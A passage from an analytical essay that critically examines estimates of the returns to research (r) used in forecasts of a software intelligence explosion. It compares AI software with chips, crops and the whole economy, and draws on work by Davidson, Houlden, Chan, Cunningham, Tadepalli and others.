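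The rest of the appendix is mostly evidence from other fields, including cost curves like Wright's from industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding. Transistors and solar panels are closer parallels, because research spending on them has grown exponentially too. Eth and Davidson also cite the growth of the whole economy, and work by Bloom and colleagues, who applied the same equation to individual sectors.

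As with Wright's law, nearly all of this evidence consists of two quantities that both grew exponentially, and a power law fits any such pair. Suppose that chip companies had suddenly raised the growth of their research from 7% to 14% a year. Under the law of motion, the growth of transistor counts would eventually have doubled too, from 35% to 70% a year, but if chips simply improve with time, that growth would have stayed at 35%. Automating AI research would be a sudden change of this kind, so forecasters rely on the law of motion where the evidence for it is weakest. Eth and Davidson think the law is more plausible than the main alternatives, but they also list it among the places where a mistake could overturn their analysis.

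Chan and colleagues cite Bloom and colleagues for the same equation. They mention computer hardware, agriculture and drug development only as evidence that returns diminish. They take their exponents from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's study of three subfields of AI. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these values, each doubling of the software takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months.

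A λ of 1.40 is unusually high for this equation. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies annual progress by 2.6, whereas economists expect researchers to get in each other's way. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, and the meta-analyses of Neves and Sequeira suggest a value well below 1. The next table changes only λ, keeping r at 1.4 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, as in the original calculation.

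| λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 82% | 23 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 91% | 44 |

Chan and colleagues also warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. Chips are a partial exception, since transistor counts grew by 35% a year, but research effort grew much more slowly. Even at Intel, it rose by less than 14% a year, or 347-fold over 43 years. Chan and colleagues expect the AI workforce to expand 100-fold over months or years after full automation. They say the American research workforce took seven decades to grow that much, but Bloom and colleagues' series rose only 23-fold in that time. At that rate, 4.3% a year, a 100-fold rise would take about 107 years, so the forecast is even further outside past experience than Chan and colleagues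 suggest.

Davidson and Houlden change the equation in two ways. First, they split research effort into thinking and computing power for experiments:

research effort = thinking^α · computing power^(1−α)

Their model keeps computing power fixed, while the amount of thinking grows in proportion to the software. Only a share α of the usual feedback remains, so r becomes λα/β. Their median values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β give an r of 1.2, and each doubling then takes 97% as long as the last. If thinking were the only input and λ and β stayed the same, r would be 2.4 and each doubling would take 78% as long. Because the formula multiplies the two inputs, a shortage of computing power slows research but can never stop it.

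The second change is a ceiling on software progress. Davidson and Houlden subtract a constant from r each time the software doubles, so that r reaches 0 at the effective limit. Bloom and colleagues didn't need to do this because they treat β as constant within each sector.

The equation also helps determine how fast progress would be at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The extra speed multiplies progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, but the extra researchers multiply it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because parallel researchers duplicate work. Together these make progress 15 times as fast. If λ were 1, as in Bloom and colleagues' work, it would be 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden compare their estimate of 15 with figures from surveys of AI researchers, which range from 10 to 28, and choose a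 more cautious median of 8.

They say they know of no good evidence on λ itself. The sector studies could not have supplied any, since most of them assume a value for λ.

### Numbers from chips and older algorithms

Some forecasts include chip research, so they need an estimate of r for chips. Tom Davidson's 2023 report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, modelled hardware research and spending on hardware as well as software. According to Forethought, he estimated that r was historically about 7 for computing hardware, and about 5 for graphics processors (the chips that run most AI) between 2006 and 2022. At these values, the cost of computing power halved five to seven times each time cumulative research spending doubled.

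These values are close to the r of 5 from transistor counts, even though they are based on the price of computing power. The agreement is reassuring for anyone modelling chips, though Forethought adds that both of Davidson's values may be somewhat too high.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, applies the economists' approach to hardware and software separately. Investment in each kind of research makes AI cheaper or more capable, AI automates more work, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can set the returns to research and limit how efficient hardware can become. The model leaves out TFP growth from research unrelated to AI, so it does not use Bloom and colleagues' r of 0.3 for the whole economy.

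Eth and Davidson use the hardware values differently, to make their estimate for software seem less surprising. They guess from several studies of algorithms that r for AI software is between 1 and 4. They concede that this "might sound incredible", but argue that it would make r for software similar to r for hardware.

That comparison shows that such a high r is possible, because another technology has had one, but not that it is likely. A comparison with farming or the whole economy would have made the same guess look far too high. The hardware values also count all research spending as effort, while the software values count only the work of researchers. Eth and Davidson later lower their range to between 0.5 and 2, since hardware would no longer be growing in the scenario they study.

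They also estimate r for software more broadly. One study found that the median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on problems with large datasets. Eth and Davidson estimate that research effort grew about 7% a year, based on the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

This is the same shortcut that gives an r of 5 for chips, but with much worse data. Most programmers don't invent algorithms, and the number of people who do may have grown at a very different rate. Progress also varied enormously between classes of algorithm. Close to half hardly improved, which would put their r near 0, while about a quarter doubled in efficiency in less than a year. Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this estimate.

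### From 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden begin with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and adjust it five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Models also improve after their main training | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
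| Researchers can no longer move to larger hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software improves | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment is the largest. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a model as though it had twice the computing power. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of the AI workforce would be as useful as the better model. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Both figures include half a doubling because the model would also need about 30% less computing power to run. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and settle on 2.

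The second adjustment covers improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools. These improvements can be large, but repeatedly improving the same underlying model may bring strongly diminishing returns. No calculation is given for the factor of 1.45.

The next two adjustments follow from holding hardware fixed. Researchers could run more experiments as computing power grew, which presumably helped them improve the software. Davidson and Houlden make only a modest cut for this because the most useful experiments are often nearly as large as the leading models. Those models have grown along with the hardware, so the number of such experiments a company can run has not risen.

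Some algorithms work well only at larger scales, so as hardware grew, researchers could also find the ones that were easy to find at each new scale. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16, the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double. Epoch AI's analysis found nine months, while OpenAI, which looked at a fixed level of performance, found 16 months.

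This correction is rough. OpenAI's data run from 2012 to 2019 and Epoch AI's from 2012 to 2022, so the extra years or the different methods could explain part of the gap. Davidson and Houlden also note that a fixed level of performance isn't the same as fixed hardware, because the hardware needed to reach that level shrinks over time. Progress on fixed hardware might be slightly faster.

The upward adjustments multiply r by nearly three and the downward ones more than cancel that, so the final estimate is close to the first mostly by coincidence. r would be about 3 if each of the five factors were 20% larger, and about 0.4 if each were 20% smaller. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which seems about right for an estimate that multiplies this many factors.

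They check the result by ignoring gains in capability and counting only how much cheaper AI becomes to run. The 1.4 then falls to about 1, because more efficient training does not cut running costs by as much. Including other ways of making models cheaper raises it to between 1 and 2, which they call broadly consistent with 1.2. But the check leaves out the last three adjustments, which should apply to running costs too. With those included, the check would give an r of about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for an r above 1 in their scenario therefore depends heavily on how much more research a more capable AI can do.

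### Does the sector evidence support the last adjustment?

Davidson and Houlden justify the final cut by saying that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may become more like the average field. They cite Bloom and colleagues and the study of 62 cost curves by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues in support.

The first half of the argument fits most of the sectors in Bloom and colleagues' results. The values of r for crops, agriculture, the whole economy and individual companies are all below 1.7. For chips, however, r is 5 when measured by transistor counts and 2.5 by TFP. A technology that became more like chips would have a higher r. The cost curves don't help much here, because they leave out research effort.

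The second half has weaker support. Both studies show that technologies differ from each other, but neither shows that a high r falls towards the average as a technology improves. Wheat and chips could have had very different values of r from the beginning and kept them.

Chips would be a good test of such a drift. The number of transistors on a chip increased tenfold more than six times between 1971 and 2014. Davidson and Houlden assume that r for software falls by a tenth of its starting value with each tenfold gain. If r for chips had fallen at that pace, it would have lost about two thirds of its starting value, and research effort would have had to grow nearly three times as fast at the end as at the beginning. We can't tell whether that happened from the average growth in research effort of 6.8% a year. In Ricón's count, research effort at TSMC and the equipment makers grew by 10.5%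 a year from 1995. This might be a sign that r fell, but TSMC was a young company then.

Davidson and Houlden calculate the size of the cut from assumptions about AI software, not from studies of crops or chips. They assume that AI software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its effective limit, and that r falls in a straight line from 1.7 to 0 along the way. Each tenfold gain therefore lowers r by 0.17. They expect three such gains by 2030, which lowers r by about 0.5.

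An effective limit is a good reason to expect r to fall eventually. How far it will have fallen by 2030 depends on how distant the limit is:

| Tenfold gains left before the limit | Fall in r per tenfold gain | r after three tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.12 | 1.3 |
| 19 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

With fewer than about seven tenfold gains left, r would already be below 1 by the time AI systems took over the research.

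Davidson and Houlden seem to have assumed too few tenfold gains by their own reckoning. Their detailed estimate is that between 6 and 16 will remain when AI fully automates AI research, with a median of 11. Adding the three gains before then makes 14 from today and leaves r at 1.3 instead of 1.2. They do use 14 in another version of their model, which starts before full automation.

The estimate of three tenfold gains is also uncertain. At the assumed rate of one every two years, three gains take six years, so the count must begin around 2024. Counting from the paper's publication in August 2025 would give between two and three.

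The straight line is also a guess. Davidson and Houlden write that it "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might get worse long before the limit if further progress needs huge experiments that nobody can run. Or r might stay near its present value until the last tenfold gain, in which case it should not be cut and would still be 1.7.

Assuming that software's r drifts towards the average across fields would not give a clear number either. The geometric mean of the six sector values of r is about 0.8, or about 0.4 without the two for chips. In proportional terms, the cut from 1.7 to 1.2 covers about half of the distance to 0.8 and a quarter of the distance to 0.4. The sector studies give no estimate of how far software should have moved towards the average by 2030.

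The adjustment has a large effect on the forecast. Davidson and Houlden spread their uncertainty about r evenly on a logarithmic scale, from a third of the median to three times the median. With a median of 1.2, r has a 58% chance of being above 1, and with a median of 1.7 the chance would be 74%. Any acceleration would also last longer with the higher median. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, compared with about two fifths if it starts at 1.7. If 11 tenfold gains are left, those distances are slightly less than two tenfold gains and about four and a half.

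The version of their model that starts before full automation begins with an r of 1.7, so it gives some idea of how this affects the final results. In that version, the chance that software progress compresses ten years of AI progress into one is 32%, compared with about 18% in the main version. The longer distance to the limit partly explains the difference.

Other forecasters have relied less on r. According to Davidson and Houlden, *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, first estimates how long human researchers would take to build superhuman AI without AI assistance, and then how much AI would speed them up. Its median forecast is faster than most of Davidson and Houlden's simulations, which give roughly a 20% chance of even faster progress. This method still has to account for diminishing returns, because an estimate of how long people would take includes a judgement about how hard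 the remaining problems are.

### What "well below 1" means

Cunningham and colleagues read Bloom and colleagues' results as showing that an elasticity is "well below 1" in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. This elasticity, 1 − β in the law of motion, is the percentage change in the amount of new progress when the technology is already 1% better and the number of researchers stays the same.

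An elasticity below 1 requires only that β is above 0, so it does not imply an r below 1. The elasticity is about 0.8 for transistors per chip, which corresponds to an r of 5. It is about 0.6 for semiconductor TFP, about −1.2 for US agricultural TFP and a little below −2 for the whole economy. "Well below 1" is therefore accurate for agriculture but exaggerated for transistors.

Cunningham and colleagues use data on AI, rather than any of the sector values, to calculate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They note that AI algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, and that staff and computing power at AI companies have also roughly tripled each year. The same shortcut, dividing one growth rate by the other, gives an r of 1.

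The rest of their calculation covers how much research AI adds as it improves. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI models. A 1% gain in software efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. If r is 1, progress keeps accelerating on its own when each extra point adds more than about 15% to research effort, because at 15% a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 1% to research effort (0.065 × 15%).

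They estimate that each point currently adds about 9%. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that AI made them four times as productive, after the company's models gained 16 points in a little over a year. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, so feedback does not yet seem strong enough to sustain acceleration.

Using a sector's value of r would change the answer. The table shows how much each extra point on the index would have to add to research effort, with the rest of the calculation unchanged.

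| Where r comes from | r | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | 3% |
| Semiconductor TFP | 2.5 | 6% |
| AI software, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate it | 1 | 15% |
| US agricultural TFP | 0.45 | 34% |
| US TFP, whole economy | 0.3 | 51% |

With either value for chips, the present 9% would already be enough. Even if the engineers had become only twice as productive, each point would add a little over 4%, still above the threshold for transistors. With the value for agriculture or the whole economy, AI would first have to become several times more useful to researchers.

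Direct evidence on AI software narrows the range of estimates for r, but the range still includes values above and below the present threshold. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to tenfold a year, when all kinds of software improvement are counted. If research effort triples each year in both cases, r is between 0.4 and 2.1. Under the 9% estimate, acceleration would sustain itself if r were above about 1.7.

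## Is AI software likely to run out of easy improvements sooner or later than these sectors?

Returns to research have diminished more slowly in AI software than in crops or the whole economy, but faster than in transistor density. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, compared with 0.2 for crop seeds, 0.3 for the economy and 5 for transistors per chip. The 90% intervals are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), but none includes any of those three sector values. Two include the 2.5 for semiconductor TFP.

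These estimates come from past research, so they don't show how long the returns will last. AI software probably has room for many more doublings than crops or the economy have had, but AI systems might achieve them in a few years. There is less reason to expect AI software to keep improving as well as chips did, because much of its past progress depended on increasingly large computers.

### How much room is left

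The table compares past improvements in chips, crops and the whole economy with two measures of AI software. The first, from Cunningham and colleagues, is the computing power needed to train a language model to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The second is an OpenAI estimate for image recognition, cited in Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought.

| Technology | Period | Improvement | Factors of ten |
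|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | about 3 million-fold | 6.5 |
| Training a model to GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.8 |
| Training an image-recognition system | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.6 |
| US TFP | since the 1930s | about threefold | 0.5 |
| Crop yields | since 1960 | about twofold | 0.3 |

Davidson and Houlden estimate that AI software will be able to improve by another 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI systems take over AI research. Even the low end is nearly as much as chips improved in four decades. They derive this range by comparing the training of an AI system with the learning a person does in 30 years.

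Davidson and Houlden assume that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a 30-year-old has learned everything they know with about 10^24 operations. They also suppose that the first AI system able to do all AI research takes 10^28 operations to train and, once trained, does as much useful research per operation as a human expert. Its training would therefore be 10,000 times less efficient than a person's, which leaves room for four tenfold improvements in efficiency. Because both numbers are uncertain, they widen the range to between two and six tenfold improvements.

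Human learning is not the limit either, so they list ways to improve on it and guess how much each might be worth:

| Source of improvement | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| More time spent on relevant material | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 times | 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 times | 100 times |
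| Combining the traits that make some people cleverer | 3 times | 10 times |
| Better learning methods than evolution found | 3 times | 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 times | 10 times |
| All of these multiplied together | about 7,000 times | about 90 trillion times |

Multiplying the items together gives a range of roughly 4 to 14 factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden suspect that some of the items overlap, so they lower the top of the range to 10. Adding the 2 to 6 factors of ten between AI and human learning gives the total of 6 to 16.

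The comparison with human learning is the firmer half, because people do learn this efficiently if the figure for the brain is about right. The comparison leaves out the evolution that shaped the brain. That is defensible, since finding a good way to learn counts as research rather than training, but AI researchers would still have to find a method as good as the one evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce.

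The list of improvements beyond human learning is mostly guesswork, as Davidson and Houlden say. Its largest item relies on a rule of thumb that a language model should train on about 20 pieces of text for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned). The brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if one second counts as one piece. By this rule the brain is severely undertrained, and the economist Tamay Besiroglu calculated that a better balance between synapses and data would save 4.5 factors of ten.

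Taken literally, this calculation implies that a network with a few hundred million connections, fewer than GPT-2 had, could learn as much as a brain with 100 trillion if it were trained on several times as much data. That is hard to believe, and Davidson and Houlden warn that the brain might follow a completely different rule. But the conclusion doesn't depend on this item, because the other six still multiply to between 700 and 900 million without it.

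Humans are unlikely to be anywhere near the most intelligent beings possible, which is another reason to expect plenty of room for improvement. Eth and Davidson point out that we are merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science. This is a good argument against a limit just above human ability, but it doesn't show whether the limit is two orders of magnitude away or twenty.

Even if the limit for AI software is distant, r could fall before software gets close to it. Crop yields probably haven't reached any physical maximum, yet r for seed research is already about 0.2. Davidson and Houlden report that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

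### Fast tests

A plant breeder has to wait for a crop to grow, and a new generation of chips may need a new factory. Chan and colleagues note that companies can use better AI software in further research almost immediately, whereas manufacturing and construction usually delay better hardware by years.

Faster tests speed up progress, but they don't necessarily postpone the point at which easy improvements run out. In the law of motion, they raise θ, the overall pace, and leave r unchanged. At the recent pace for the main stage of training, about one factor of ten every two years, the 11 factors of ten in Davidson and Houlden's median estimate would take 22 years. If progress were eight times as fast, which is their median guess for the start of full automation, and could somehow stay that fast to the end, those gains would take less than three years. Software could therefore improve far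 more than chips did and still run out of easy improvements much sooner.

Tests help keep r high if they take less time or compute as the technology improves. Better corn doesn't shorten the growing season, but better AI software can let an experiment run on less compute. Eth and Davidson give the example of algorithms so efficient that a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. The same hardware could then run more and more experiments.

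That only works if small experiments remain useful. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software intelligence explosion would not be possible if experiments had to grow in step with the largest models. They think it is unclear whether experiments must grow that way.

GPT-4 provides some encouraging evidence, because OpenAI predicted several of its properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If every experiment had used a thousandth of the computing power of a final run, that 90% would have been enough for 9,000 experiments per final run. OpenAI may well have run fewer,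 larger experiments, but the breakdown is not public.

AI software research faces a delay similar to a growing season, since the longest training runs take three months or more, about as long as a corn crop. Davidson and Houlden tried a version of their model in which companies use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training as progress speeds up. This changed the chances of very fast progress over a year by no more than two percentage points. Training time therefore seems to be less of an obstacle than the cost of experiments, if companies can keep shortening training runs.

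### New lines of improvement

When one method stops yielding gains, researchers can sometimes switch to another. AI researchers, for example, can turn from a model's main training to fine-tuning or tools. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single innovation in fine-tuning or tools often improved performance in a particular domain by more than a fivefold increase in training would, and occasionally by as much as an increase of about 100 times. These gains multiply with those from better training, so a field that seems to have run out of improvements by one measure may still be improving quickly by another.

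Eth and Davidson think counting such gains might double their estimate of r. That may be too generous, since a fivefold gain at one kind of task isn't a fivefold gain in research ability. Crop breeders also had new methods, including genetic modification, and needed them just to keep yields rising at a steady or slowing pace.

Data could be another continuing source of improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. They think companies can gain only once from better filtering of the text used in the main training. The practice problems and feedback used later in training look easier to keep producing, and AI systems might help.

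Chan and colleagues add that the supply of internet data is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can get around this shortage by attempting problems and checking the answers automatically. AI research has many tasks of this kind, so the feedback loop might avoid the shortage for longer than fields such as biology, where answers often require slow real-world experiments. So far, the evidence that this works is much better for problems with checkable answers than for vaguer parts of research, such as choosing which problem to work on.

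### Gains that depended on bigger computers

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and some software improvements may have depended on that growth.

The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is the best-known example. Its efficiency gains are large for models trained with a lot of computing power but relatively small for models trained with little. Researchers with only small computers would have had much less reason to adopt it.

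A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, found that algorithms for the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. On a logarithmic scale, progress on small models was 44% as fast. If the same research effort produced both, r for small models is also 44% of r for the largest. Multiplying Ho and Whitfill's range for r of 1.2 to 1.9 by 44% lowers it to about 0.5 to 0.8.

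This is close to Davidson and Houlden's correction for fixed hardware, which used different data and cut r to 56% of its previous value. Neither correction quite fits the scenario that forecasters care about. Researchers probably try hardest to improve their largest models, so small models may improve slowly partly because few people work on them. And if hardware were fixed, researchers would still have today's largest computers, rather than going back to small ones.

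To show how serious the problem could be, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithms help only up to the level that the available computing power can exploit:

capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and computing power) × computing power

With 100 units of computing power, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further, to 1,000, adds no capability until there is more hardware. In this scenario, an AI workforce could discover much better algorithms but lack the hardware to run them.

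Reality is surely less extreme, because algorithms for small models have kept improving, though they may be improving more slowly than before. Davidson and Houlden cite an Epoch AI finding that the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level once rose 100-fold in three years. Cunningham and colleagues put the total gain over seven years at 700-fold. If the seven years include those three, efficiency would have risen about 4.6-fold a year during the three and only 1.6-fold a year during the other four. The 100-fold and 700-fold figures come from different calculations, which could account for some or all of the difference between these rates.

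Researchers who took the easiest improvements at each new scale may have left many others behind. If hardware stopped growing, they could go back for those, and returns might fall more gradually than the figures for small models suggest. Nobody has tested this on models near the current maximum size.

Other sectors had similar help. Farmers raised yields partly with fertiliser and irrigation, and chipmakers built increasingly expensive factories, so the values of r for those sectors may also overstate the returns to research. But those industries kept using their extra inputs, whereas a software intelligence explosion by definition happens without more hardware. In practice the amount of hardware would probably keep growing, so this objection counts more against progress from software alone than against fast AI progress in general.

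### Algorithms that stopped improving

AI software is a collection of algorithms, and algorithms have improved at very different rates. Eth and Davidson derived an r of 4 for algorithms in general from a 2021 study by Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson. In that study, close to half of the algorithm families hardly improved over several decades.

Some families of algorithms stop improving because they reach a proven limit. For example, mathematicians have shown that any method of sorting a list by comparing its items needs at least a certain number of steps, and programmers have had methods that come close to that minimum since the 1940s. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for training AI systems, so large gains may be possible, but researchers could also be closer to a limit than they realise.

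The AI estimates vary a lot too. According to Eth and Davidson, Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (finding the best plan within a set of constraints), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. OpenAI found that training efficiency doubled every 16 months for image recognition but every 25 days for the computer game Dota, though the Dota figure covers a much shorter period.

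People tend to measure progress in fields that have progressed, so a forecaster who looks only at image recognition and language models is likely to overestimate r for a typical algorithm. This bias matters less if further progress continues to depend on the algorithms behind today's AI, which we already know have improved quickly, than if it depends on components that nobody has studied because they have barely changed.

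One component that improves slowly can hold back a whole system. Suppose training has two steps that each use half of the computing power. If researchers cut the computing power needed for one step by a factor of ten, the total falls to 55% of what it was, so efficiency rises only 1.8-fold. A 100-fold cut would raise efficiency 1.98-fold, and eliminating the step entirely would only double it. Cunningham and colleagues use a similar model to argue that AI progress could come in spurts that end when almost all the remaining computing power goes to the parts that AI can't improve.

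Some parts of AI software also have little room to improve. Chips spend much of their time running small programs called kernels, which carry out the basic calculations in an AI model. If a kernel already uses half of a chip's capacity, research can at most double its speed on that chip. Researchers can tell almost immediately whether a kernel has become faster, so kernels are an obvious place to use AI. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is this easy to check, and less with designing new kinds of model. The early gains from automation could therefore come from the parts of AI software that will run out of improvements soonest.

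They also say that AI systems left to optimise algorithms on their own may quickly hit diminishing returns, as many people have informally observed. This is suggestive, but better systems might easily get past the point where today's get stuck.

A component that stops improving limits the gains from improving the others, but how much this matters depends on how quickly researchers can replace it. AI researchers can abandon an entire design, as they did when the transformer replaced earlier kinds of language model, whereas corn breeders must still produce corn. AI companies have not published enough about their software to show which parts have produced most of the recent gains, so it's hard to say how often such a replacement is needed.

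### Why did chips hold up so well?

Chips are the strongest evidence that a technology can improve a millionfold without steeply diminishing returns. But their r is higher than AI software's partly because the two figures count different inputs. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from an r of about 5 for chip technology, which counts all research spending. If people's work makes up 60% of that effort, the r for their work alone is about 3. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 1.2 to 1.9 for AI software, which counts only researchers.

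They then adjust the figure for chips much as Davidson and Houlden did for software. Better chips let companies train more capable models as well as run more of them, which they think doubles r to 6. They lower it to perhaps 4 because returns get worse over time, and lower it again because experts say the current approach to chipmaking is nearing fundamental limits, but they still think r is comfortably above 1. They put the chance that better chip technology would sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 65%, compared with about 50% for software. These are rough judgements from what they call a rough research note, but they too consider chips the more promising case.

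One plausible reason chips improved so much is that engineers could repeat the same basic improvement. Halving the width of every feature fits four times as many transistors into the same area, so the whole 3 million-fold increase since 1971 required at most about 11 halvings. There was also plenty of room to shrink, since the features on Intel's first microprocessor were about 10 micrometres wide, or roughly 40,000 silicon atoms.

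AI software has few improvements that researchers can repeat many times. The closest parallel may be storing a model's numbers less precisely, which saves memory and computing power. But going from 32 bits per number to one takes only five halvings, and no further halving is possible. Davidson and Houlden list several ways to improve on human learning, but each is a different idea, and most are worth a factor of between 3 and 100. Progress of that kind depends on finding new ideas to replace the old ones.

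Chip engineers also understood the physics well enough to predict roughly how a smaller transistor would behave before they could make one. Similarly, AI researchers can often predict how well a larger model will perform from the results of smaller ones, but they have no theory for predicting how much a new training method will help. They generally have to try it, so in this respect their work is more like plant breeding than chip design, although they get results much faster.

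A growing market, the other usual explanation, accounts for why chip companies could afford 18 times as much research, which kept progress steady, but not for why each doubling took only slightly more research than the last. AI software clearly has a growing market too. But once AI systems did all of the research on AI software, growth in research effort would come mainly from improvements in the software itself, so the size of the market would matter less than it did for chips.

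These explanations fit what happened, but with a single case we can't tell which mattered most. Chips also did better on some measures than others, with single-core speed falling behind transistor counts. Something similar could happen to AI software if the cost of training models to a given test score kept falling while their usefulness for research levelled off. Cunningham and colleagues consider a milder version of this plausible, in which AI gets much better at narrow, easily checked optimisation tasks but remains less effective at finding major breakthroughs.

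## How should a sector estimate be turned into a prior for AI software?

Before using an r of 5 from chips, or 0.3 from the whole economy, as a prior for AI software, a forecaster has to convert it. Bloom and colleagues counted everything companies spend on research, but better AI software would add only labour. They also measured progress in transistors, bushels and TFP, and none of these can do research. Two factors would correct for the differences:

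r for software that improves itself = α · η · r for the sector

Here α is the percentage by which research effort rises when labour alone rises by 1%, and η is the percentage by which AI labour rises when the technology gets 1% better. α can at least be estimated, but η depends on what counts as 1% better, which can't be determined from the sector data.

### Counting only the labour

Chan and colleagues note that their r is lower than an r based on total spending, because they hold computing power roughly constant and let only labour grow. The formula that Davidson and Houlden use for thinking and computing power gives the size of the difference. If everything a research budget buys besides labour stays fixed, the returns to labour are λα/β, which is α times the r based on total spending.

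With an α of 0.5, r falls from 5 to 2.5 for transistors and from 2.5 to 1.25 for semiconductor TFP. It falls to about 0.23 for US agriculture and 0.15 for the whole economy. For transistors, r stays above 1 as long as α is above 0.2, and for semiconductor TFP as long as α is above 0.4. For agriculture and the whole economy, r was already below 1 before the conversion, which can only lower it.

α should be the value for AI research, because labour would grow there while computing power stayed fixed. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, α equals labour's share of the research budget. Without figures from AI companies on that share, 0.5 is a guess. With an α of 0.25, the estimate would be 1.25 for transistors and about 0.6 for semiconductor TFP.

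The formula also assumes that α stays the same however lopsided the mix of inputs becomes, which Davidson and Houlden call an important assumption of their model. This means the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power is 1, so a company can always make up for scarce experiments with more thinking, at a steadily worsening rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that estimates of this elasticity range from no substitution to easy substitution.

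The difference matters a lot when labour grows quickly. If the elasticity were 0.61, the value *GATE* uses for substitution between tasks, and α started at 0.5, a tenfold increase in AI labour would reduce α to about 0.19. The r of 5 for transistors would then convert to about 0.9 instead of 2.5, so even the most favourable sector value would no longer support acceleration.

Cheaper experiments would reduce the discount on r. If better software cut the cost of experiments as fast as it cut the cost of running AI researchers, the full r would apply.

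Estimates of r for AI software may need the same correction, even though they count only researchers. If software improved by 28% a year while the number of researchers grew by 20%, the estimate of r would be 1.4. But if computing power for experiments also grew by 20% a year and α is 0.5, researchers would have supplied only half of the growth in effort, and the returns to their labour alone would be 0.7. If computing power grew by 40% a year, those returns would be about 0.47. Davidson and Houlden make a smaller correction of this kind when they cut r by a quarter.

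### What counts as a doubling of software?

Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when a company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same hardware. They convert other improvements into copies. If a new model takes the same compute to run as the old one but speeds up research as much as a second copy of the old one would, that also counts as a doubling. This definition makes η equal to 1, but progress is hard to measure in those units.

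According to Chan and colleagues, existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level. But only the efficiency of running a trained model converts directly into the number of AI researchers, and the returns to research might be different for that kind of efficiency.

Tadepalli estimates r by comparing software progress with staff growth at leading AI companies. After removing the effect of better hardware, the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year, while staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by the logarithm of the second gives an r of 1.36. But the efficiency figure comes from a few openly available models over a short period, so Tadepalli averages it with three estimates of training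 efficiency. This lowers the pace of software progress to 2.5-fold a year and r to 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

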